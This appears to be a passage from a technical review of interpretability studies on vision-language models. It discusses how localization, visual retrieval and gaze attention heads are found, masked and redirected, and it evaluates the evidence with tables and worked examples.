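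The method is "training-free" only in the sense that Kang and colleagues did no further training. Liu and colleagues had already trained LLaVA-1.5 on RefCOCO and another dataset of described regions, so the model had seen many such descriptions paired with locations. The original LLaVA was trained without these two datasets, and its three heads still reach 80.3% on RefCOCO. Training on referring expressions therefore doesn't seem necessary for localization heads to appear. However, GPT-4 wrote the original LLaVA's training conversations from captions and box coordinates for COCO, the photo collection that RefCOCO is based on, so the result doesn't show that these heads would appear without any information about locations.

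### Why three heads, and why the same three

Kang and colleagues varied the number of heads from one to five and measured the masks on RefCOCO.

| Number of heads | Average of ten models | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5 | 70.3 |
| 2 | 66.0 | 73.1 |
| 3 | 67.1 | 74.2 |
| 4 | 65.4 | 74.1 |
| 5 | 58.9 | 65.4 |

A single head achieves most of the score that three heads reach, and adding a fourth does not improve it. The printed average of 65.4 for four heads overstates the drop, because the ten scores behind it average 66.6, half a point below the result for three heads.

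Adding a fifth head lowers the score in every model. Kang and colleagues suggest that extra heads may add noise or be redundant. Noise seems the better explanation, because a redundant head would highlight the same patches and leave the combined map mostly unchanged. The sum weights all heads equally, so one that often attends elsewhere can spoil a good map.

They also tested the selection procedure itself on LLaVA-1.5-13B. They used each criterion alone and then both together. For each version, they compared a fixed set of three heads, ranked by selection frequency, with three heads chosen anew for every image. These are the box accuracies on RefCOCO:

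| Criterion | Fixed heads | Heads chosen anew for each image |
|---|---|---|
| Attention sum only | 23.9 | 23.7 |
| Spatial entropy only | 31.3 | 29.8 |
| Both | 87.2 | 67.4 |

Both criteria are needed. A head can put a lot of attention on the image but spread it everywhere, as in map B. It can also form a single cluster while putting very little attention on the image. If every weight in map A were a tenth as large, the mean would shrink by the same factor and the entropy would still be 0, but the attention sum would be only 0.042.

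The fixed set of heads scores 87.2, almost 20 points more than the 67.4 from choosing heads again for every image. This suggests that the same heads locate the described object whether it is a mug, a zebra or a person. If different heads did this for different images, a fixed set would often be wrong, while choosing again for every image could find the right ones.

Kang and colleagues give another possible reason for the gap. The method that chooses heads anew for each image uses only the shape of each map, so it may choose a head with a perfect cluster on the wrong object. The 67.4 could therefore reflect a poor selection method, and the best heads might still vary between images. Choosing the head with the highest true IoU for each image would settle this by showing how much a perfect choice could gain over L15 H39 and the other two fixed heads.

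In later work, *Structural Self-Teaching for Compositional Generation in Unified Multimodal Models*, Park and Han (2026) start from the criteria of Kang and colleagues but rank the heads separately for each phrase, because they observed that different phrases in a complex scene often depend on different heads. They study models that both interpret and generate images. They use attention maps to locate each phrase of a caption, such as "a checkered car" or "a chair", in a training image, then use these locations to teach the model to generate better images.

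To guard against misleading clusters, their version suppresses attention sinks before scoring the maps and gives better-scoring maps more weight in the total. The resulting maps stayed about as accurate when the captions grew from 3 facts to 10, measured against masks from another model. This makes it more likely that the selection method caused some of the gap in LLaVA-1.5-13B.

A fixed set of heads can also handle several phrases if the query token changes. For captions that name more than one object, Kang and colleagues used the attention from each noun instead of the last token, so "boy" and "girl" each got their own map from the same heads. On a benchmark of such captions, DeepSeek-VL-7B scored 66.7, compared with 65.7 for F-LMM. The two findings are compatible because a few heads may be the best choice on average while others do better on particular phrases.

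### The third banana from the right

Kang and colleagues show a failure in which LLaVA-1.5-13B has to find the banana described as "third from right" in a photograph with a row of bananas. Localization head L15 H39 attends to both the third and the fourth banana from the right.

The head attends to the right kind of object in roughly the right place, but it does not single out one banana. Neither criterion would detect this error. If the two bananas touch, their patches form a single group with an entropy of 0, just like a correct map. The box is then likely to cover both bananas. If they are equally large and side by side, its IoU with the correct banana is at most 0.5, so any further error makes it fail.

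Kang and colleagues say this case suggests that vision-language models have trouble with exact locations. But the map doesn't show where the problem starts. The model may have failed to count the bananas in an earlier layer, or counted correctly and not passed the result to this head. One example also can't show how often such errors happen.

### What reading attention leaves open

Kang and colleagues only examined attention weights. They didn't mask or redirect the three heads, as Gandikota and Bau later did with heads chosen by the same criteria, so LLaVA might answer a question about the mug just as well without these three. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the heads may provide only indirect support when the model generates text as usual.

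*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* offers some indirect evidence. In its activation patching experiments on 50 images, most of the heads that affected LLaVA-1.5's box coordinates were in layers 11 to 16. Zeroing the most influential heads lowered accuracy much more than zeroing heads with little influence. L14 H24 and L14 H13 are in these layers, but so are 190 other heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B.

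## Visual retrieval heads and what happens when they are masked

Kang and colleagues left open whether LLaVA needs its localization heads. Park and colleagues took up that question by searching for heads whose removal stops a vision-language model from locating the object a description refers to. They called these visual retrieval heads.

The term "retrieval head" comes from work on text models, where *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) describes heads that fetch a fact from anywhere in a long text. To find these heads, researchers hide a short passage, the "needle", in a long irrelevant text and ask the model a question about it. According to *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025), a head's score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copies into the answer, so a head that copies six of ten tokens scores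 0.6. This score misses heads that help the model paraphrase, and it can't work for a photograph, which has no words to copy.

### Scoring a head against a known box

Park and colleagues therefore gave the model an image and a referring expression, such as "the mug on the left", and had it write the object's bounding box as text, for example as four numbers for the edges. The dataset supplies the true box, so the researchers know which image patches the model should use.

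They noticed that most earlier searches fit one general formula. For head $h$ and example $s$, it is

$$\Theta_h(s) = \frac{1}{|Q_s|} \sum_{t \in Q_s} \Phi_{j \in K_s}\,[a_{tj}], \qquad \bar{\Theta}_h = \Omega_s\,[\Theta_h(s)]$$

Here $K_s$ is the set of image tokens whose patches overlap the true box, $Q_s$ is the set of query tokens, and $a_{tj}$ is the attention weight from query token $t$ to image token $j$. The formula leaves three choices open:

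- The query tokens $Q_s$ can come from the prompt, which says what to look for, or from the answer, where the model writes the box.
- The function $\Phi$ can add up the weights in the box, or give 1 if the token with the most attention is in the box and 0 if it isn't.
- The function $\Omega$ can average a head's scores over all examples, or count how often the head is among the top scorers, which amounts to a vote.

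Suppose the blue mug covers three patches and the answer has four tokens, one for each edge of the box. (The weights are made up, and a real model may need several tokens per number.)

| Answer token | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Sum in the box | Largest weight elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left edge | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Top edge | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Right edge | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
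| Bottom edge | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

If we sum the weights on the mug's tokens, the head's score is the average of 0.40, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20, which is 0.35. If we look only at the most-attended token, the head scores 1 for the left and right edges and 0 for the other two, for an average of 0.5. At the top edge, the mug's tokens together have more weight than any other token, but the head scores 0 because one token elsewhere has a weight of 0.25, more than any single mug token. An attention sink could have this effect at every step.

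Averaging and voting can also rank heads differently. Say this head scores 0.35 on one image and 0.02 on two others, while a second head scores 0.12 on all three. The first head has the higher average (0.13 against 0.12). But if a score of 0.10 is enough to be among the top heads on each image, the second head gets three votes and the first gets one.

In the four models that Park and colleagues studied most closely, fewer than 15% of heads scored above 0.001 on RefCOCO, and between 0% and 4% scored above 0.005. If these scores follow the printed formula, a head that scores 0.005 gives the object an average of 0.5% of its attention. A high rank therefore doesn't mean that a head attends mostly to the object.

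### Which query tokens find the heads that matter

Three choices with two options each make eight possible scores. Park and colleagues took answer tokens, summed weights and averaging as their default, then changed one choice at a time. For each version they masked the top heads, by setting their outputs to zero, and measured how often the model still wrote a correct box on RefCOCO. Averaged over the four models, which found 90.4% of the objects when nothing was masked, the accuracy that remained was as follows:

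| Heads masked | Random heads | Default | Prompt tokens instead | Most-attended token instead | Voting instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90.3 | 74.4 | 73.7 | 63.3 | 71.8 |
| 10 | 89.9 | 30.0 | 50.4 | 31.6 | 30.2 |
| 20 | 89.6 | 17.2 | 30.1 | 28.4 | 19.4 |
| 50 | 88.4 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 13.1 | 12.6 |

Lower numbers mean the search found heads that are more important to the model. Park and colleagues conclude that the choice of query tokens matters most, that using answer tokens finds the heads with the largest causal effect, and that the other two choices matter little.

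The results at ten heads support this well. Qwen3-VL-8B kept an accuracy of 80.5% without the ten heads found from prompt tokens, but only 33.4% without the ten found from answer tokens. The support is weaker at 20 heads, the number used in most of their experiments. Switching to the most-attended token weakens the effect of masking almost as much on average as switching to prompt tokens, and in InternVL3.5-8B it weakens it more (64.0% accuracy remains, compared with 45.7%). In Qwen2.5-VL-7B none of the choices matters, since every version leaves about 8%. By 50 heads, prompt and answer tokens work equally well as queries on average. Both searches probably find most of the important heads, with the answer-token search ranking them higher.

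The default score also suits the test, because Park and colleagues both select and test the heads while the model is writing a box. Kadir and Sonntag instead gave Qwen3-VL-8B a photograph and had it choose the label from four options by writing a single letter. Without masking, the model gave the correct letter a probability of 0.995. Blocking 100 selected heads from attending to the image lowered this to 0.88 when the heads were found from the words of a request like "Find the truck", but only to between 0.96 and 0.98 when they were found from the answer to the same request.

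For this task, prompt tokens were the better choice for finding the heads. Kadir and Sonntag also masked the heads found this way at only some of the tokens. Masking them at the question and the options had the full effect, while masking them at the last token, where the model chooses the letter, had none. This is probably because a model that writes only one letter has to collect the visual information beforehand, while a model that writes coordinates can attend to the image again for each number.

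On five other models and a wider set of questions, heads found from answer tokens mattered more in three models and less in two, so neither kind of query token was clearly better. The advantage of answer tokens is therefore well supported for writing bounding boxes, but not for answering questions in general.

### Masking twenty heads

Twenty heads are 1.7% of all heads in Qwen3-VL-8B and 2.6% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Park and colleagues covered four models in the ICML 2026 version of their paper and eleven, built on eight families of language models, in the full version. The table shows the accuracy of all eleven models on RefCOCO, in per cent.

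| Model | Nothing masked | 20 random heads masked | 20 visual retrieval heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2 | 86.1 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.3 | 91.1 | 20.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.6 | 92.5 | 8.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.5 | 88.9 | 32.1 |
| Magma-8B | 68.8 | 64.0 | 7.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B | 85.8 | 77.8 | 5.0 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 73.6 | 73.2 | 11.6 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 93.0 | 91.6 | 21.4 |
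| InternVL2.5-8B | 90.0 | 86.8 | 11.4 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 86.4 | 85.8 | 10.0 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Vision | 74.2 | 73.8 | 18.0 |

According to the abstract, masking visual retrieval heads lowers accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, but InternVL3-8B loses almost 85. Elsewhere in the paper, 7.2% and 7.5% are described as the accuracy "drop" in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but the relevant figure's caption and the tables show that these are the remaining accuracies, so the drop is about 79 points. Masking random heads usually has very little effect, though LLaVA-NeXT loses 8 points.

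Only the first four models were tested on all five benchmarks, and their scores collapsed on every one. On Toloka, whose descriptions come from crowd workers, Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 67.4% to 1.1%. On RefSpatialBench, which has many spatial relations, the four models scored between 39% and 47% before masking and 6% or less after. RefSpatialBench has only 100 examples, and masking random heads lowered two of the models' scores there by 7 and 10 points.

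Accuracy drops abruptly as more heads are masked. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B on RefCOCO, it is 79.3% with the top five heads masked and 9.7% with the top ten masked. Either the heads can compensate for one another until too few remain, or one of the heads ranked sixth to tenth matters far more than its rank suggests.

Park and colleagues searched for the heads again on Toloka and found the same top five as on RefCOCO, except that L19 H15 replaces L18 H16. Masking those five reduces accuracy on Toloka from 67.4% to 7.0%. L19 H15 may help explain this drop, but the descriptions also differ between the two datasets, and Park and colleagues don't report masking L19 H15 alone.

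Kadir and Sonntag object that Park and colleagues compared their heads with only one random set of 20. This probably matters less for masking than it sounds. When Kadir and Sonntag masked the image from 250 random sets of 100 heads, matched by layer, the effect on their multiple-choice test was close to zero almost every time, so an unlucky draw probably doesn't explain losses of 50 to 80 points.

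Their second, more serious objection is that a drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show whether the masked heads carry the visual evidence or are needed for everything the model does.

### Well-formed boxes in the wrong place

The types of error partly answer this objection. Park and colleagues sorted the failures of Qwen2.5-VL-7B into outputs that a program can't read as a box and readable boxes that miss the object. When they masked the visual retrieval heads, unreadable outputs stayed rare, and misplaced boxes accounted for most of the damage. Asked for "the mug on the left", the masked model still writes four numbers in the right format, but the box might enclose the green mug or an empty part of the shelf.

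Similar errors occur when the model answers in words. In one example, the intact model answered that a utility bike in the picture was purple, while the masked model answered that the bike was not clearly visible. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) reports the same two kinds of failure on long inputs that mix text and images. With a few retrieval heads removed, models made up evidence or answered that the context they needed was missing.

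These errors are also useful for training, because a well-formed box in the wrong place is a good example of what a model should not write. Park and colleagues generated 6,000 pairs of boxes, each with one from the intact model and one from the masked model, and trained the intact model to prefer its own. Its accuracy rose by an average of 0.78 points over three benchmarks. The gain was small, but larger than when the second box came from a model with random heads masked.

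Box accuracy is a limited measure of reference because it scores all misses alike. When the target is the blue mug, a box around the green mug fails because the model has chosen the wrong object. A box around only the blue mug's handle also fails, although the model has chosen the right object and just drawn the box badly.

A model can lose the ability to locate an object precisely and still identify roughly where it is. In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the image tokens on an object with an average token. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy at locating the object fell from 84.5% to 19.6% (averaged over three overlap thresholds), but its accuracy at naming the object's position relative to a second object fell only from 96.1% to 94.8%.

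### The same heads in other tasks

Questions that don't ask for a box avoid this problem. Park and colleagues took the heads they had found on RefCOCO and masked them on seven question-answering benchmarks. These are the accuracies for Qwen3-VL-8B, in per cent:

| Benchmark | What the questions test | Nothing masked | Random heads masked | Visual retrieval heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAW | attributes such as colour | 74.8 | 74.3 | 51.0 |
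| Spatial457 | properties of a single object | 78.2 | 76.4 | 36.9 |
| SpatialRGPT | the size of an object | 50.8 | 46.2 | 22.9 |
| CV-Bench | spatial reasoning | 87.6 | 87.1 | 68.7 |
| MMStar | a mix of visual skills | 63.0 | 63.3 | 47.7 |
| CountBenchQA | counting | 88.4 | 89.6 | 74.5 |
| MathVista | mathematics with figures | 66.5 | 69.4 | 43.0 |

Masking the visual retrieval heads lowered accuracy in all 28 combinations of four models and seven benchmarks, by between 9 and 41 points. Masking random heads never lowered it by more than 5 points. So the visual retrieval heads do more than help a model write coordinates. Two of the largest drops were on questions that don't involve relations between objects, despite the names of the benchmarks. The evaluation used only the single-object questions from Spatial457 and only the size questions from SpatialRGPT. To answer these, the model still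 has to find the object the question refers to.

Park and colleagues call this shared ability "visual reference resolution". Setting a head's output to zero also removes whatever the head reads from the text, which could explain part of the loss. Kadir and Sonntag found that text matters for heads of this kind. When they cut the links from their 100 heads to the text, the probability of the right answer fell by 0.65 on questions that need no image, though doing the same to 200 random heads did similar harm. Cutting the links to the image left these answers unchanged.

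Such a side effect is plausible on MathVista. In Kadir and Sonntag's multiple-choice version, Qwen3-VL-8B chose the right answer 87% of the time with the right picture and 73% with an unrelated one. If so much of the answer can come from the words, a loss of 23 points might not be entirely visual. Park and colleagues don't report masking only the heads' links to the image or testing the masked models on text alone, either of which would separate the two explanations.

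### Heads at the same positions in related models

The vision-language models Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B both build on the language model Qwen2.5-7B, but they have different encoders, projectors and training data. Park and colleagues found visual retrieval heads at many of the same positions in both models.

On RefCOCO, the two models share 15 of their top 20 heads. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, which both come from Qwen3-8B, share 18 of 20. Two random sets of 20 heads in models of this size would share less than one head on average.

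Park and colleagues then masked the heads of one model at the positions they had found in its relative. The clearest figures are for two models built on Llama 3:

| Heads masked | Magma-8B | LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 85.8 |
| 20 random heads | 64.0 | 77.8 |
| The model's own top 20 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| The other model's top 20 | 0.0 | 5.8 |

Masking the borrowed head positions hurts Magma more than masking its own. A score of exactly zero on 500 examples is a little suspicious, because even badly placed boxes are sometimes right by luck. Magma may have stopped writing usable boxes, but the error breakdown covers only Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so it can't confirm this.

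The simplest explanation for the shared positions is that the heads already did something similar in the language model, and that training with images extended it. This fits a result for text in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, where versions of a model trained further for chat or longer texts use the same retrieval heads as the original. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) studies Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL models tuned to transcribe text in images. The tuning kept most of the relevant heads but changed how strongly each one mattered. These heads overlapped with general copying heads.

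None of this shows what L19 H17, the top head in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, did before the model was trained on images. Finding out would require testing the same head in Qwen2.5-7B.

### How few examples the search needs

The default search uses 200 descriptions with true boxes. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Park and colleagues found nearly the same top 20 heads with only 5 to 10 descriptions. Using one random answer token works as well as using the whole answer. Masking the resulting heads leaves an accuracy of 7.2% with one token and 7.5% with the whole answer. Adding the prompt tokens to the answer tokens doesn't help much, and it makes the search clearly worse in Qwen3-VL-8B, where masking leaves an accuracy of 29.9% instead of the 20.4% with answer tokens alone.

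The choice of descriptions has some effect on which heads the search finds. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, RefCOCO and RefCOCOg give the same 20 heads in a slightly different order, although descriptions in RefCOCOg are more than twice as long. Toloka gives 15 of the same 20. Because the search needs so few examples, researchers can repeat it on a new model with little compute, provided they can read the model's attention weights and have a few images with bounding boxes.

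### What masking leaves open

Park and colleagues worked with one image at a time, and they propose studying several images, video and mixed documents next. They also leave open what information a head takes from the object it attends to. A head attending to the blue mug could pass on the mug's colour, its position in the picture, or just a signal that the described object has been found. Masking the head removes all of these together, so it can't show which one the head passes on.

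Park and colleagues suggest activation patching as a next step. Liu and colleagues have used it on one of the same models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with pictures edited to remove the object. They found that single heads had weak and widely spread effects on the coordinates, which seems to conflict with a collapse after masking 20 heads.

Both results can be true. If each head carries part of the information, restoring one won't bring back the box, just as masking only the top five did little harm on RefCOCO. Liu and colleagues also copied activity only at the prompt tokens, so their method would miss anything a head reads from the image while the model writes the answer.

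## Gaze heads and what happens when their attention is redirected

Park and colleagues masked heads to test whether a model needs them. Gandikota and Bau redirected the attention of 100 of the 1,152 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to test whether these heads determine which part of an image the model describes. They call these gaze heads because the heads' attention moves to whichever part of the image the question is about or the model is describing.

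### Why comic strips

In a comic strip with six panels side by side, it is mostly clear where a head should attend at a given moment. If a question is about the fourth panel, the relevant image tokens are the ones in that panel, and researchers know in advance which tokens these are. When the model narrates the story, its text shows which panel it has reached. The target is harder to identify in a photograph of a kitchen, where a sentence about cooking might draw on the stove, the person beside it or the whole room.

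Gandikota and Bau used strips from a collection of 3,948 comics to search for the heads, then tested those heads on 500 new strips from an image generator. Each new strip keeps the same main character but never repeats an action, object or place, so even a short answer usually fits only one panel. The model gets the whole strip as a single image.

### The gaze score

For each strip, the model answers six questions, one about each panel. Gandikota and Bau take a head's attention weights from the last token of the prompt and add up the weights on each panel's image tokens. The six questions give a 6 × 6 matrix, with a row for each panel asked about and a column for each panel attended to. They average the matrix over 500 strips. The gaze score is the mean of its diagonal:

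$$\text{gaze score} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{kk}$$

Here $A_{kj}$ is the attention the head gives to panel $j$ when the question is about panel $k$. A head that always attends to the panel being asked about has all its image attention on the diagonal.

The score uses raw weights. The alternative would be to divide each row by its total first, so that only the split between panels counts. These four invented heads show the difference:

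| Head's attention | Total on the image | Gaze score | Score after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 on the panel asked about, 0.02 on each other panel | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 0.01 on the panel asked about, 0 on the others | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 on every panel | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 0.60 on the first panel, whatever the question | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The second head gives 99% of its attention to text, so it is very unlikely to be how the model gets information from the panel. Dividing would still give it a perfect score and rank it above the first head, while using raw weights ranks it last.

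Raw weights also have a drawback. The last two heads score ten times as high as the second head, even though their attention doesn't depend on the question and the second head's does. This probably matters little at the top of the ranking. Most heads in Qwen3-VL-8B score 0.05 or less, while a few score above 0.5. The top 100 are mostly in layers 20 to 28, the same layers in which a "read in reverse" signal changes which panel the model picks.

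### Attention during free narration

The search uses questions that name a panel, so the heads might respond only to such questions. Gandikota and Bau therefore asked the model to describe all the panels in order and recorded the heads' attention at every token it wrote. They accounted for the length of the value vectors, as Kobayashi and colleagues recommend.

The 100 gaze heads attend to the first panel while the text describes it. Their attention jumps to the second panel within a few tokens of the text moving on, and it follows the text this way through all six panels. If the prompt asks for the panels in reverse order, the attention runs from the sixth panel to the first, so the heads aren't just scanning from left to right. A set of 100 random heads shows no such pattern.

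The evidence for this is a series of plots, with no number for how closely attention and text agree. A follow-up from the same laboratory, *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026), gives one for photographs. Qwen3-VL-8B answered questions such as "What animals are in this image?" with a list. At the comma after each item, a smaller set of 32 gaze heads attended more to the object that came next than to the one just named in 83.6% of lists.

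### Redirecting a hundred heads

Gandikota and Bau redirect a head's attention by adding a number, $\delta$, to the chosen panel's scores and subtracting it from those of the other panels. A larger $\delta$ moves more attention. Suppose a head gives 0.10 of its attention to the chosen panel, 0.50 to the other panels and 0.40 to text. Adding $\delta$ to a score multiplies its exponential by $e^\delta$. With $\delta = 1$, the three shares become 0.32, 0.21 and 0.47, so most of the attention is still outside the chosen panel. With $\delta = 10$, the chosen panel gets more than 0.999. This fits the measured results, in which 33.2% of answers described the chosen panel with $\delta = 1$ and 79.8% with $\delta = 10$. The main experiments use $\delta = 10{,}000$, which leaves no attention on text.

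Redirection was tested on two tasks. In the first, the model must briefly state the main action in the strip, and without redirection it tends to summarize the whole story. In the second, the prompt asks what is happening in "this panel", a referring expression without a clear referent, so the model normally describes the first panel or the whole strip. If redirection works, the heads' attention determines which panel the phrase refers to.

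In one comic strip about a cat, redirecting the gaze heads' attention from panel to panel produced six different answers to the same question: the cat discovered a treasure map, dug, explored underwater, explored a jungle, discovered a gem and explored space.

A second language model, Claude Sonnet, chose the panel that best fitted each answer. Incoherent answers counted as misses, as did answers almost identical to the one the model gave without redirection. Across 3,000 combinations of strip and panel, 83.1% of the answers and 79.4% of the narrations described the panel to which attention was redirected, compared with 16.7% expected from guessing.

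Redirecting 100 random heads from layers 20 to 35 gave 14.6% on the first task. Redirecting all 1,152 heads gave 0.9%, because the model no longer wrote coherent text. This is as one would expect, since heads that attend only to one panel cannot pass on the words of the question or the text the model has already written.

The control result depends on which random heads are used. When Gandikota and Bau drew them from the lower half of the ranking instead, 38.6% of answers described the chosen panel. This is less than half the result for gaze heads but more than twice the chance level, so not all random heads fail. Kadir and Sonntag found no advantage over random heads in a different test on this model.

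The result also depends on how the question is worded. Across five versions of the first task, the result for gaze heads ranged from 64.7% to 83.1%, and the headline figure comes from the most favourable wording. Random heads never exceeded 16.2%, and the gap was at least 50 points in every version.

### How many heads it takes

The effect has a clear peak. These are the percentages of answers about the chosen panel on the first task:

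| Heads redirected | Highest gaze scores | Random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36.0 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 45.3 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 63.2 | 15.3 |
| 75 | 76.3 | 13.5 |
| 100 | 83.1 | 14.6 |
| 125 | 79.4 | 13.3 |
| 150 | 75.6 | 14.5 |
| 200 | 73.0 | 14.5 |

Redirecting five heads, less than half a percent of those in the model, gives results at twice the chance level. The other heads still attend to the whole strip, which may be why five aren't enough for reliable control. Redirecting more than 100 heads starts to affect those that the model needs for writing fluent text, and the results get worse.

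Gandikota and Bau also redirected heads selected by other methods. Redirecting the top 100 heads by Kang and colleagues' criteria for compact attention maps gave 60.2%, and redirecting the top 100 by total attention on the image gave 69.0%. The differences were larger with only ten heads, where gaze heads gave 45.3%, heads with compact maps gave 24.3%, and heads chosen by total attention gave 10.0%. Gandikota and Bau conclude that the best heads to redirect are those whose attention changes with the question.

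The comparison may be unfair to Kang and colleagues, who measured compactness separately for each image and description. Gandikota and Bau averaged each head's attention over all six questions and all the strips before measuring compactness. A head whose attention shifts with the question could have a compact map for each question but a spread-out average, so this version of the test may reject the heads that work best.

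### Switching panels in the middle of a narration

In the strongest demonstration of control, the researchers pointed the gaze heads at a new panel every 50 tokens while the model wrote 300-token narrations. Each strip had its own scrambled schedule in which no panel kept its usual place, so no schedule started with the first panel.

The order in which the model described the panels had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the schedule, where 1 would be a perfect match. With random heads the correlation was slightly negative, as expected if the intervention had no effect. These schedules put no panel in its usual place, so a left-to-right narration has an average correlation of −0.2 with them.

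One narration of a six-panel strip followed the schedule 2, 4, 3, 5, 1, 6. The model numbered its paragraphs "1, 2, 3" as usual, while their content changed with the redirected heads. Gandikota and Bau take this as a sign that separate mechanisms handle the numbering and the visual content. That is plausible, since the model can continue a numbered list from the text alone. The writing got worse, though, as the list went up to nine and items seven and eight were identical.

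Gandikota and Bau got a weaker result from a stricter test, in which a judge assigned a panel to each of the six segments without seeing the schedule. The judge's assignments matched the schedule for 71.1% of segments with gaze heads and 16.4% with random heads. The rank correlation with the schedule was 0.59 instead of 0.87. The narrations also had a correlation of 0.26 with the ordinary left-to-right order, whereas following the schedules perfectly would give about −0.2, so the model's usual order evidently still has some influence.

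### Redirecting heads in photographs

The heads identified using comics also follow the text when the model describes a photograph. As the model describes a room, their attention moves to the easel, then the plant, then the globe. Their attention matches the text less closely than in comics because, unlike comic panels, objects in a photograph have no borders around them.

For a measurable test, Gandikota and Bau used COCO photographs. They redirected the top 100 heads to the annotated box around one object and asked for the main object in "this part of the image". As with "this panel", the words don't identify a region. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the object in the box:

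| Object size in pixels | Objects tested | Gaze heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (over 96²) | 8,897 | 80.3 | 36.6 |
| Medium (32² to 96²) | 12,569 | 76.2 | 19.4 |
| Small (about 27² to 32²) | 1,986 | 61.7 | 18.6 |
| All | 23,452 | 76.5 | 25.9 |

The high control figure for large objects is not surprising, because the model would often name a large object anyway. Medium and small objects are a better test, and on those the gaze heads do three to four times as well as random heads.

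The result for small objects covers only the largest of them. Gandikota and Bau left out boxes smaller than 750 square pixels, which removed about four fifths of COCO's small objects. In Qwen3-VL-8B, one image token covers roughly 32 × 32 pixels, so even the remaining small objects fill only about one token. The judge in this test was also told which object was the target and may have graded vague answers leniently.

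### Does the model need its gaze heads?

These experiments push the heads much harder than any ordinary question would. Gandikota and colleagues used a gentler method in their follow-up. Each image was a strip of four panels, each with a shape that had a letter inside. The model had to answer questions like "What is the letter inside the star?"

They ran the model on a second strip, where the answer was in a different panel, and copied only some heads' queries at the last token into the first run. Suppose the star is in panel 2 of the first strip and the second strip's answer is in panel 4. If the copied queries control where the model reads, the model should now give the letter from panel 4 of the first strip. The model gave the predicted letter in 74.0% of cases with the 32 heads that worked best in this kind of test, and in 64.2% with the 100 gaze heads from the comics. Copying queries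 from random heads never had this effect. The copied queries come from a normal run, so the steering probably doesn't work only by forcing heads into an unnatural state.

Yet the model can usually answer without these heads. Gandikota and colleagues blocked the top 200 heads of the comics ranking from attending to the image at the last token, and 98.9% of the answers were still right. Blocking the set of 32 left 88.2% right. Information about the letter had also passed from the image to the tokens between the word "star" and the end of the prompt. When the researchers blocked this route together with the 32 heads, only 2.6% of the answers were still right. The smaller Qwen3-VL-2B is less able to answer by other routes, and blocking its 16 gaze heads lost about three quarters of the answers.

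Other heads match "star" to a panel earlier in the prompt, and this match determines which panel the gaze heads read from. When the researchers changed the earlier match but left the queries of the 32 gaze heads unchanged, the model still gave its original answer in 98.4% of cases.

The wording of the question also limits how well the heads can redirect the answer. In a six-panel version, the model had to list the letters of the several panels with the right shape. Copying queries moved the next answer to a chosen panel in 88.2% of cases when that panel had the right shape, 22.4% when it had the wrong shape, and 0.6% when the model had already listed its letter. Redirection works best when the question leaves the referent open, as "this panel" does.

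### Ten models

Gandikota and Bau repeated the search and the redirection in nine other models. For each model, the table shows the number of heads that gave the best result on the first task and the percentage of answers that were about the chosen panel. "Trained" means that, according to Gandikota and Bau, the developers trained the image encoder together with the language model. A frozen encoder keeps the weights it had before that training.

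| Model | Encoder | Heads at the peak | Gaze heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | trained | 10 | 68.6 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | trained | 75 | 72.9 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | trained | 100 | 83.1 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | trained | 500 | 70.2 | 12.0 |
| Ovis1.5-8B | trained | 100 | 68.7 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | trained | 90 | 66.2 | 0.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | trained | 140 | 62.7 | 31.0 |
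| LLaVA-1.5-13B | frozen | 160 | 39.0 | 13.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | frozen | 100 | 35.3 | 26.7 |
| Bunny-3B | frozen | 10 | 8.3 | 0.0 |

Redirecting ten heads in Qwen3-VL-2B works well enough that Gandikota and Bau offer a browser demonstration in which the model describes whichever panel is under the cursor. The 32-billion-parameter version requires redirecting 500 of its 4,096 heads. Redirecting all the heads had a success rate below 3% in every model.

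The figures for gaze heads are slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the best number of heads on the same strips that they used for the final result. Redirecting random heads as a control in Qwen2-VL made almost all of its output incoherent, so the 0.0% result doesn't show that coherent answers did not describe the chosen panel. In InternVL3.5-8B, redirecting 25 or 50 random heads worked better than redirecting the same number of gaze heads (40.7% against 36.0% with 50). Gaze heads did clearly better only in larger sets.

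### Why LLaVA and Bunny might be different

Gandikota and Bau suggest that the frozen encoders are responsible. LLaVA and Bunny use encoders that other groups trained to match whole images with captions. Such an encoder may capture what an image is about without giving each patch a distinctive vector, which would make it hard for the language model's heads to pick out one panel. Training the encoder together with the language model could fix this.

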